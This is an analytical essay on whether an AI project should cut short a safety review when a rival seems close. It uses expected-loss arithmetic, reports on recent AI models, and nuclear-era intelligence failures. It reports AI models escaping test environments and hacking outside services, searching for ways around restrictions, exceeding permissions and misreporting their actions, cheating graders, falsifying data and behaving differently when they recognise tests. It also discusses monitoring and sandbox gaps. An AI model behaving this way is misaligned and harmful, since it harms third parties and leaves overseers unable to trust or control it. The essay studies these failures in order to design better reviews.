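In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most extreme version of the hard view, and their "anyone" includes a careful international project. On their view both h and r are close to 1, so hurrying has an expected loss close to 1, and waiting is better unless the rival is almost certain to deploy. But they would see little value in voting on whether to hurry or wait if the project still meant to deploy at the end.

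Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a range of possibilities similar to the three cases, without choosing among them. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are deliberate misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should develop one.

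It did warn that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that developers should act as if they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. The warning gives a partner deciding how to vote a reason not to lower their credence in the hard case very far just because today's models behave well. It also casts doubt on the review. If the two scenarios look alike, ordinary tests may not distinguish them, and f in the hard case will be closer to 50% than to 5%.

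Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). In the terms used here, he might put h low for a model like today's and much higher for the kind of system that would lead the partners to consider an emergency vote.

In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira debates Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who thinks security failures will give people many chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop development. If he is right, fewer failures would become catastrophes, which would lower both h and r. The partners would then be closer to the easy case, and the vote would depend mostly on how bad the rival's victory would be. Korman's view doesn't justify routinely skipping tests, since people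 can only learn from failures they notice.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent training models on human feedback, is much more worried. In lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he expects developers to take more care, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also calls any such number a subjective opinion.

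The coin-flip estimate applies to AI development worldwide, not to a single deployment. If a partner still used it as the average h across the easy and hard cases, the implied credence in the hard case would be about 55%, far above any threshold in the table.

Christiano's short-term estimates imply a takeover risk of roughly 30% if superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) arrives within the next year, assuming a takeover would require it. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the overall risk of a takeover in that year is nearer 10% than 1%, and he gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives in that time on the current path. The 30% figure is more relevant to the partners' vote because they would be assuming that something very powerful had arrived or was about to.

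### How much care reduces the risk

People who agree about the level of danger may disagree about how much anyone can do about it. In 2023 Christiano argued that very good, well-implemented responsible scaling policies could cut the risk dramatically, perhaps tenfold. Such policies commit a developer to stronger protections, or to a pause, when its models reach certain dangerous abilities. He reasoned that warning signs would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that developers could then either manage the danger or stop.

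A commenter found the tenfold figure far too high, arguing that much of the difference between good and bad outcomes comes from how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, developers succeed without the policy, and if it is extremely hard, a pause of a few years is not enough. The commenter thought it would take some luck for the difficulty to fall in the range where extra effort changes the outcome.

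Christiano replied that he had in mind international regulation, not just voluntary promises. He argued that a world that had paused a $10 trillion industry over safety might put about a thousand times more effort into the problem than a careless one. He added that if alignment proved extremely difficult, a very good policy would also require a much longer pause. The commenter was partly persuaded, but still guessed that strong regulation would reduce the risk by a factor of about 1.25.

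These estimates concern policies for the whole world over several years, so they don't translate directly into the value of one review. If they did, a full review that cut the risk tenfold in the middle case, where h is 25%, would make f 2.5% and the break-even risk about 19%, and the partners should wait. If it cut the risk by a factor of 1.25, f would be 20%, the break-even risk would be about 31%, and they should hurry. The answer changes at a factor of about 2.3, so partners who disagree about the vote in the middle case could ask each other whether six more weeks of review would at least halve the risk, which is easier to discuss than alignment difficulty in general.

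Eli Lifland and a co-author made one of the few attempts to quantify the value of effort to reduce AI risk. They considered Karnofsky's imaginary company, Magma, and estimated that doubling or halving that effort would shift the relative risk by between 0.1% and 10%. They asked how much the risk would rise if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared, and divided that increase by the chance of success before the loss. Lifland's central estimate was 3% and his co-author's was 0.4%.

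The effect in percentage points is smaller still. Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and 3% of that is 0.75 points. His co-author gave it a 56% chance, and 0.4% of that is 0.2 points. Much like the commenter, Lifland attributed most of the variation to background facts about how hard alignment is, which people cannot change. If a full review improved the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 0.75 points, almost any rival that was close and more dangerous than the project would justify hurrying.

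There is good reason to think a review achieves more than this. Lifland and his co-author were estimating the value of people who try to make AI safe, and those people fail if alignment is too hard. A review can also stop a deployment. In the hard case, this lowers the risk from the project's own system from 90% to 5% even if nobody solves alignment, provided the reviewers recognise the danger and the partners obey.

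Christiano made a similar point in the exchange. He thought a policy needs consistent standards under which more than 90% of unsafe systems are rated unsafe, but does not have to classify systems reliably as safe or unsafe. If t is 90% in the hard case, then f is 9%, and waiting has an expected loss of 35%, compared with 90% for hurrying. The commenter thought 90% was too low a standard, and that a higher one would require the world to keep up the pause for longer. Other countries might refuse to join or might pull out, and open models would keep improving in the meantime. This would raise q for the partners.

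The sceptical argument is therefore strongest when partners expect the project to pass review eventually, whatever the review finds. If everyone knows the project will deploy in the end, the review is useful only for the repairs it leads to, and these may achieve little if alignment is very hard.

### Evidence from 2026 that failures can be fixed

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent experiment. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, acted as an automated researcher and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours.

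Each agent studied earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on a small open model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

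In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Their methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

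A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to what a joint project would face. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

If a project could repair its own model within three days, partners could obey an adverse verdict and probably still deploy before the rival. Assuming a steady rate, a rival with a 30% chance of deploying within six weeks has about a 2.5% chance of deploying within three days. In the middle case, that lowers the break-even risk for overriding the verdict from 20.9% to about 6%.

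In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a related problem that matters more for the hard case. People would be in the weaker model's position if they had to supervise a system more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

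### Reasons to doubt that this carries over

All of these experiments need a score that the agents can improve. Chen and colleagues admit that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to measure. Others may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each experiment slow. The hard case consists largely of failures like these, so success on ten familiar failures is better evidence about the middle case than about the hard one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

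Automated researchers may also be least trustworthy on the work people most need them to do. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and co-authors that automating work that is hard to supervise can be dangerous because human judges will miss the agent's mistakes. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds the problem of scheming, in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could produce flawed safety work that looks sound.

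Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that checked its plans. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, but says this may not be true of future models.

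Christiano expects something similar. According to Patel, Christiano thinks better scoring and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there are also risks in not using powerful AI when others are using it. The partners therefore cannot decide how to vote from his pessimism about alignment alone.

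### What the companies' own assessments add

AI companies' latest assessments of their own models are fairly reassuring. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in its Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent review of the document Anthropic published with the model, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. But he complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He also disputes its finding on how much the model speeds up AI research. If he is right about that, the model's successor will arrive sooner, and a good rating for the current model will go out of date sooner.

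Outsiders have had limited means of checking such ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August 2026 analysis for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Partners in a joint project should want more access than this before using a developer's estimate of h to justify hurrying.

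In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The reports show that ordinary training still produces behaviour that developers did not intend, but six published cases cannot establish how often it would produce a catastrophe. A model that exceeds its permissions in an office task may also be far from one that could threaten a country.

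The company's tests are somewhat informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that scored better on a test also tended to behave better in real use. Models that often reasoned about how the test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in the test, which is the reverse of what many people would expect. These results support a value of t above zero for familiar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses other AI agents, with a lot of computing power, to search for failures that are rare or that no existing test covers.

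OpenAI also warns that evidence which established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Partners will vote on suspending the review when the rival, and probably the project too, has reached a level of ability that nobody has handled before. Their favourable test results will mostly come from weaker models, so they should be slow to lower their credence in the hard case below 13% on the basis of those results.

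## What a shortened safety review can and cannot find

In the middle case, the vote depends on whether finishing the review would cut the risk by a factor of about 2.3. Partners can judge that only if they know what the reviewers would do in the remaining weeks. More staff or computing power can speed up some tests, but not those that depend on laboratory work or on watching the model for a long time.

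### The parts of a review

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a published review of the flagship model that the company released on 3 September 2026. A joint project would need the same kinds of tests and a written safety case for its board.

| Part | Question | What more people or computing can speed up | What needs calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What could the model do at most? | Automated tests, and experts working in parallel | Laboratory studies with people, and new tests when the old ones no longer work |
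| Alignment tests | Does it do what its developers intend? | Thousands of short simulated tasks | Watching it work on long tasks in real use |
| Outside testing | Do independent testers agree? | More testers at once | Learning how the model behaves and following up surprises |
| Security checks | Can the model get out, or an intruder get in? | Automated attacks on the project's own defences | Repairing the flaws and moving work to the repaired systems |
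| Safety case | Does the evidence show that the risk is acceptable? | Drafting and checking | Waiting for the other parts, then reading and arguing |

OpenAI took a little under four weeks to determine whether Astra's hacking ability was "critical", the level at which its policy requires protections even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company had concluded Astra was at that level. Between those dates, OpenAI ran more automated tests and had experts try the model against well-defended software. It also built a new test from recently disclosed flaws, in case Astra had seen the answers to an older one during training. Nobody can prepare such a test far in advance, because the flaws must be newer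 than the model's training data.

Testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon takes longer, because the most direct method is to study people doing related laboratory work with its help. OpenAI instead relied mainly on four sets of questions about laboratory work. Astra scored above the warning level on three of them, so the company treated its ability as "High" as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might eventually change this. A joint project could also assume the worse answer on other slow tests until the results arrive. This saves time only if the project's protections are already good enough for that answer.

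Computing power helps most with short alignment tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work with AI models and had Astra redo the last step of each. An automated judge flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A hurried review that replayed only 1,000 tasks would have a slightly better than even chance of finding no serious misbehaviour, and the partners might read that as a clean result.

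Finishing the safety case mostly depends on finishing the other parts of the review, but somebody also has to evaluate it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends protections, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A joint project would have to convince more people, who would also want time to check the figures. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly. That error had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but partners who vote on the day the results come out could rely on results with a similar error from a more important test.

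### Failures that appear only in long use

The best evidence that some tests need calendar time comes from a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, after giving some staff access to the model, the company saw kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. In one case the model spent an hour looking for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models had given up.

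OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately. It then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

More computing cannot substitute for weeks of observing a model in real use. Running a thousand copies of a model for an hour does not show what one copy would do in its second week. Observing real use also carries action risk, because the project has to start using the model before it knows whether the model is safe. Limited access with close monitoring reduces that risk, but it also limits how much reviewers see each week.

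A project that shortens its review by dropping everything slow will tend to keep the evidence about familiar failures and lose the evidence about new ones, which is a poor trade-off for a model much more capable than its predecessors.

### A model that failed its tests

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and in some tests did not accurately report its actions. The company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. OpenAI plans to find out what caused the decline in safety and keep working on the model.

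A shortened review might well have caught this too. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, so OpenAI must have had results for both models on those tests. Existing tests are usually the quickest part of a review. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping the quick tests, but weaker evidence for keeping the extra weeks of a full review.

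It also shows a company obeying an adverse verdict, which Free Press Journal calls rare for a major developer. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and was postponing an improvement. Partners who feared that a rival was about to deploy something far more dangerous would find it harder to stop.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

A more serious failure happened during the tests themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the activity began on 8 July, and the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next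 day.

OpenAI had warnings before the incident. A security alert on 27 June led its staff to one of the tests, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July investigators found that the models had compromised an internal service. The company made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the incident began. It now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

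The tests were already producing the warnings, so running more of them would not have fixed this. Somebody had to take the warnings seriously and work out what else the models might be able to do. People under pressure to finish a review are likely to do this badly, since it means stopping work to investigate something that may turn out to be harmless.

Capability tests are also dangerous in themselves, because developers switch off some safeguards to see the model's full ability. The danger remains when outsiders run the tests. OpenAI has disclosed that Irregular, one of its outside testers, accidentally gave OpenAI models internet access during a test meant to be offline. A project that wants to run twice as many tests in half the time needs four times as many secure places to run them, and it has less time to check that each place is secure.

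OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it used that time to strengthen the barriers around its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every run in which models could use tools. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August.

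These two weeks of work did not find every weakness. On 20 September, a model in training that OpenAI had meant to keep offline exploited another gap and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under the August rules, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this alert was highest-priority, staff acted too late even though the monitoring system had detected the problem quickly enough.

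OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models for 11 days. It writes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it used its strongest models to attack its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the models found previously unknown flaws and some ways to reach the internet, though none they could easily have used without the monitors detecting it. The company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

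In 11 days, AI agents found weaknesses that the August work had missed, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to speed up security checks with computing. But nobody knows how many weaknesses are left. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several more in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Partners should allow time for someone other than the developers to check the repairs, because otherwise they have only the developers' word that the flaws are fixed.

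### When a model recognises the test

More testing helps less if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested in 41% of samples, and in 51% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, partly for this reason and partly because Apollo had so little time.

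A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Astra attacked software suppliers outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was, the result is weaker evidence about real use. The institute was still reluctant to dismiss the result, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and had then gone beyond their permissions.

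OpenAI had run its own test of much the same question. It gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that the model had no permission to attack, and Astra never attacked it. The two tests differ in several ways, so both results may be correct, but partners who had seen only OpenAI's would have been much too confident. A shortened review should therefore keep some testing by people who did not build the model, even if that leaves the developers less time for their own tests.

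Better tests can reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in only 9.6% of cases. On tasks where neither model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But excluding the other tasks only removes cases where a model puts its awareness in writing, and OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Replaying real work also requires many past tasks, which a joint project might not have for a new kind of system or for its intended emergency use.

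If the model recognises most tests as tests, running the same tests for extra weeks will barely lower h. The partners should then change the tests or stop relying on the delay.

### Testing time under competition

Outside testers provide the clearest records of safety reviews done with too little time. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and had fast access with visible reasoning for only two of them. The AI Security Institute said limited time made its analysis of how easily people could monitor the model less thorough, and it did not complete the tests in which Astra would have acted as an agent. Neither organization blamed competition for the lack of time. But Apollo was testing a nearly final version, and a tester who arrives that late will have little time unless the developer is willing to delay the release.

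The interval before internal use may be even shorter. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, discusses a model that OpenAI began training on 28 August. By its estimate, about 10,000 copies of the model were working on a famous mathematics problem at once by 1 September. It argues that nobody could have known by then that the model was aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. If the company applied that rule here, and the commentary's dates are right, the evaluation took at most four days.

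Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported in March 2026 that AI companies were loosening safety rules in the race to be first. Its main example is a change in Anthropic's policy on when to delay a model, not how long to test one, so the evidence that competition has shortened particular tests is mostly indirect. OpenAI's decisions are some evidence against that effect, since it delayed Astra and shelved its successor while competing with several other companies. A partner can reasonably expect pressure to shorten the review, but that pressure may not always succeed.

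### When to stop reviewing

The earlier comparison was only between deploying after a hurried review and finishing the full one. The partners can also stop the review on any day in between, so they need to know when another day is no longer worth the delay.

Suppose a successful deployment always stops the rival (s = 1). If the project deploys today, its expected loss is h. If it reviews for one more day, h falls a little, but the rival may deploy during that day, in which case the partners face an expected loss of R instead of h. They should keep reviewing as long as

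daily fall in h > p × (R − h)

where p is the rival's chance of deploying that day.

The middle case can serve as an example again, with h starting at 25% and R at 58%. Assume that no amount of review can bring h below 5%, and that the other 20 points halve every 30 days. After t days,

h = 0.05 + 0.20 × 2^(−t/30)

The rival has a 30% chance of deploying within 90 days, spread evenly enough that p stays at about 0.4% a day for as long as it has not deployed. The chance that it has still not deployed after t days is 0.7^(t/90), which can be called u. The expected loss from a plan to deploy on day t is then

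(1 − u)R + uh

On the first day, review lowers h by about 0.46 percentage points. The delay offsets 0.13 points of that gain, which is 0.4% of the 33-point gap between R and h, so another day is clearly worthwhile. The benefit then shrinks as the reviewers have fewer problems left to find, while the expected loss from delay grows because more is lost if the rival gets there before a safer model.

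| Day of deployment | h | Fall in h per day (points) | Cost of a day's delay (points) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.46 | 0.13 | 25.0% |
| 14 | 19.5% | 0.33 | 0.15 | 21.6% |
| 30 | 15.0% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 19.8% |
| 41 | 12.8% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 19.5% |
| 60 | 10.0% | 0.12 | 0.19 | 20.2% |
| 90 | 7.5% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 22.7% |

The best delay is about 41 days, with an expected loss of 19.5%, compared with 25% for deploying at once and 22.7% for reviewing for the full 90 days.

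Skipping the review would give up its most useful days, but keeping the last seven weeks of it would, in this example, add about three points of risk. The partners do not need to find the exact best day, because any delay between 30 and 60 days is within 0.7 points of the best one. A fixed minimum period could therefore do nearly as well as a daily calculation, and it would be harder to manipulate.

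The best delay depends heavily on how likely the rival is to deploy soon. The partners should review for about 89 days if the rival has a 10% chance of deploying within 90 days, but for about nine days if that chance is 60%. Deploying without any review is best only when the chance is above roughly 72%. If deploying first might not stop the rival, the partners gain less from hurrying and the best delay is longer.

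Speeding up the review would reduce the expected loss more than choosing the right day to stop it. If extra staff and computing halved the removable risk every 15 days instead of every 30, the best delay would fall to 34 days and the expected loss would fall by more than four percentage points, to 15.3%. The partners could achieve this without suspending anything. Anyone who proposes shortening the review should first have to show that the project has already given the reviewers all the staff and computing they can use.

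### If the review finds little, or finds it late

Nobody has measured how quickly a safety review reduces risk, so the halving curve is an assumption. It suits a review that runs its most informative tests first and gets less from each later test.

A review is not worth waiting for if it can remove very little risk or removes it too slowly. With h still starting at 25% and the removable part still halving every 30 days, the partners should deploy at once if that part is less than about 5.7 points. The sceptical commenter guessed that strong regulation would reduce risk by a factor of 1.25, which would remove only five points. If 20 points are removable, the partners should still deploy at once if halving them takes longer than about 106 days.

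Bad news during the review is usually a reason to extend it. Suppose that on day 41 the reviewers discover a fault that puts h back at 25%, and they could again remove 20 points of it at the same rate. If the rival has not deployed and its daily chance of doing so is unchanged, the partners face the same choice as at the start and should review for another 41 days. The days already spent no longer affect the comparison, though the partners may feel that they have waited long enough.

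The daily rule goes wrong when the main result comes late. Suppose h stays at 25% for 59 days and drops to 10% on day 60, when a long observation of the model in use ends and the developers have fixed the problems it revealed. Partners following the rule would stop on the first day, because h does not fall that day. Yet waiting until day 60 has an expected loss of 20.2%, well below the 25% from deploying at once. With a drop of that size, waiting is better as long as the result arrives within about 94 days.

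The worst plan would be to wait for most of that time and then deploy without the result. If the partners deploy on day 41, they have taken 41 days of risk from the rival and learned nothing, and their expected loss is 30%. If the rival has not deployed by then, the result is only 19 days away, and waiting for it has an expected loss of 13.5%, against 25% for deploying immediately.

Partners considering cutting a review short should therefore ask for a schedule that lists each unfinished test, when its result is due and how much that result could change h. Two weeks without new findings may mean that the reviewers have nothing left to find, or that the test most likely to reveal something has not finished.

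## Judging how close, how careless and how harmful the rival is

How long the partners should keep testing depends heavily on how soon the rival is likely to deploy. They have to estimate q from reports that the rival is "close", which may come from a leaked test result, a large purchase of chips or a boast. They also need r, the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe, and v, the loss if it works as the rival intends.

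AI companies already face a smaller version of this problem. Several reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor has a similar model with weaker ones. They argue that their own model would then add little to the risk that already exists (its "marginal risk"). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), splits this decision into three checks: whether the competitor's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, whether its safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing one's own would leave the total risk unchanged. Williams and colleagues expect errors at every check, and the errors they describe would all make a company more likely to relax its safeguards.

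### How close the rival is

Williams and colleagues worry about false positives, in which a company overestimates a competitor's model and relaxes its own safeguards for no good reason. Developers find even their own models hard to judge. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 while it was still working out whether the model needed them. An outsider may have little more than the competitor's papers and press releases, which can be incomplete or exaggerated, or rely on tests that nobody can compare.

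The value of q depends on both the rival's capability and whether it would deploy before the review ends. If there is a 60% chance that the rival has a dangerous model, and a 50% chance that it would then deploy within the review period, q is 30%. Intelligence services may have good evidence for the first number but almost none for the second, which depends on what the rival's leaders want.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race nor public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying about a race comes from American technology companies, which the three compare to earlier groups that had inside information and an interest in competitive policies,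 and that exaggerated a foreign threat. Their argument is a good reason to ask who produced a warning, but it is weaker evidence against a secret programme, which would leave few public signs.

### A worked false alarm

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival is close. The partners' intelligence services raise a warning 90% of the time when the rival is close and 20% of the time when it isn't.

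Out of 1,000 such occasions, the rival is close on 100, and the services warn the partners on 90 of those. The rival is not close on the other 900, but the services still warn the partners on 180 of them. Only 90 of the 270 warnings, or one in three, are right.

If q is 0.3 when the warning is true and zero otherwise, partners who have just heard a warning should set q at 0.1. In the middle case, where the risk is 25% after a hurried review and 5% after a full one, this lowers the break-even risk for a hurried review from 20.9% to 10.3%. Waiting is better at either value of q, because 25% is above both figures. If the hurried review left a risk of 15% instead, partners who took the warning at face value would hurry, while partners who allowed for false alarms would wait.

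Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the few close rivals that the services miss. A warning would be right about 67% of the time if the false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 5%, but only 36% of the time if the services instead caught every close rival.

A warning from people who want the project to move faster deserves less weight, since they might well have raised it anyway. If they give such warnings half the time when the rival is not close, their warnings are right one time in six, and the break-even risk falls below 8%.

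A second, independent warning with the same error rates would raise the chance that the rival is close from 33% to 69%, and the break-even risk to 16%. Warnings from two agencies that rely on the same defector are not independent, so they count as one.

### What earlier estimates got wrong

In 1942 American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb before they did. That June, Arthur Compton, who headed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no access to intelligence on the German programme. According to the Nuclear Museum, officials allowed for a German lead of up to two years. Without firm evidence to the contrary, they also assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the support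 of all German industry.

In fact, Germany decided at about that time not to make a bomb a priority. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied that the Americans could not accept this as final until they had explained away the evidence against it. Houghton (2013) writes in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, that American intelligence discovered in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war, but the Manhattan Project continued.

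Groves' standard of proof was defensible for a wartime weapons programme, when a false alarm mainly wasted money and effort. It would suit the partners badly, because acting on a false alarm would expose everyone to the risk from their own system. It also makes warnings uninformative. If the services raise a warning whenever they cannot rule out that a rival is close, they will do so almost as often when it is far away as when it is close, and a warning will leave the partners with about the 10% estimate they started with.

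The missile gap was another false alarm. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in intercontinental missiles. One national estimate projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief predicted 50 by mid-1960. The Soviet Union had four in place by then, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

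The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates reasonable but wrong. Analysts had good data on bomber production, but the CIA (1961) admitted at the time that missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence, such as Soviet military thinking and the way the country usually developed weapons. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the error partly to the impression made by the surge in Soviet missile development and space flight from the summer of 1957. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth about these missiles, so the American error probably lay in the assumptions. Spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed the information gap only in late 1961, according to the CIA (1975).

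A rival's impressive AI demonstration could mislead the partners in the same way, because it is much better evidence of what the rival can do once than of what it is about to deploy. Photographs may also help less this time because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

American analysts made the opposite mistake with the first Soviet atomic bomb. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was even remotely possible, and mid-1953 as the most probable. A later CIA study finds both dates in use by July 1948 and again in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. In July 1948, the analysts thought a bomb was most likely about five years away, but it arrived in 14 months. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear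 Test, September 1949* reports that CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date three days before President Truman announced the test.

Houghton blames the failure partly on the government dismantling much of its atomic intelligence organisation after the war. Analysts then had so little information from inside the Soviet Union that they based many estimates solely on how long the work had taken Americans and Germans. Compton had also reasoned from the American programme, but he expected a bomb too soon.

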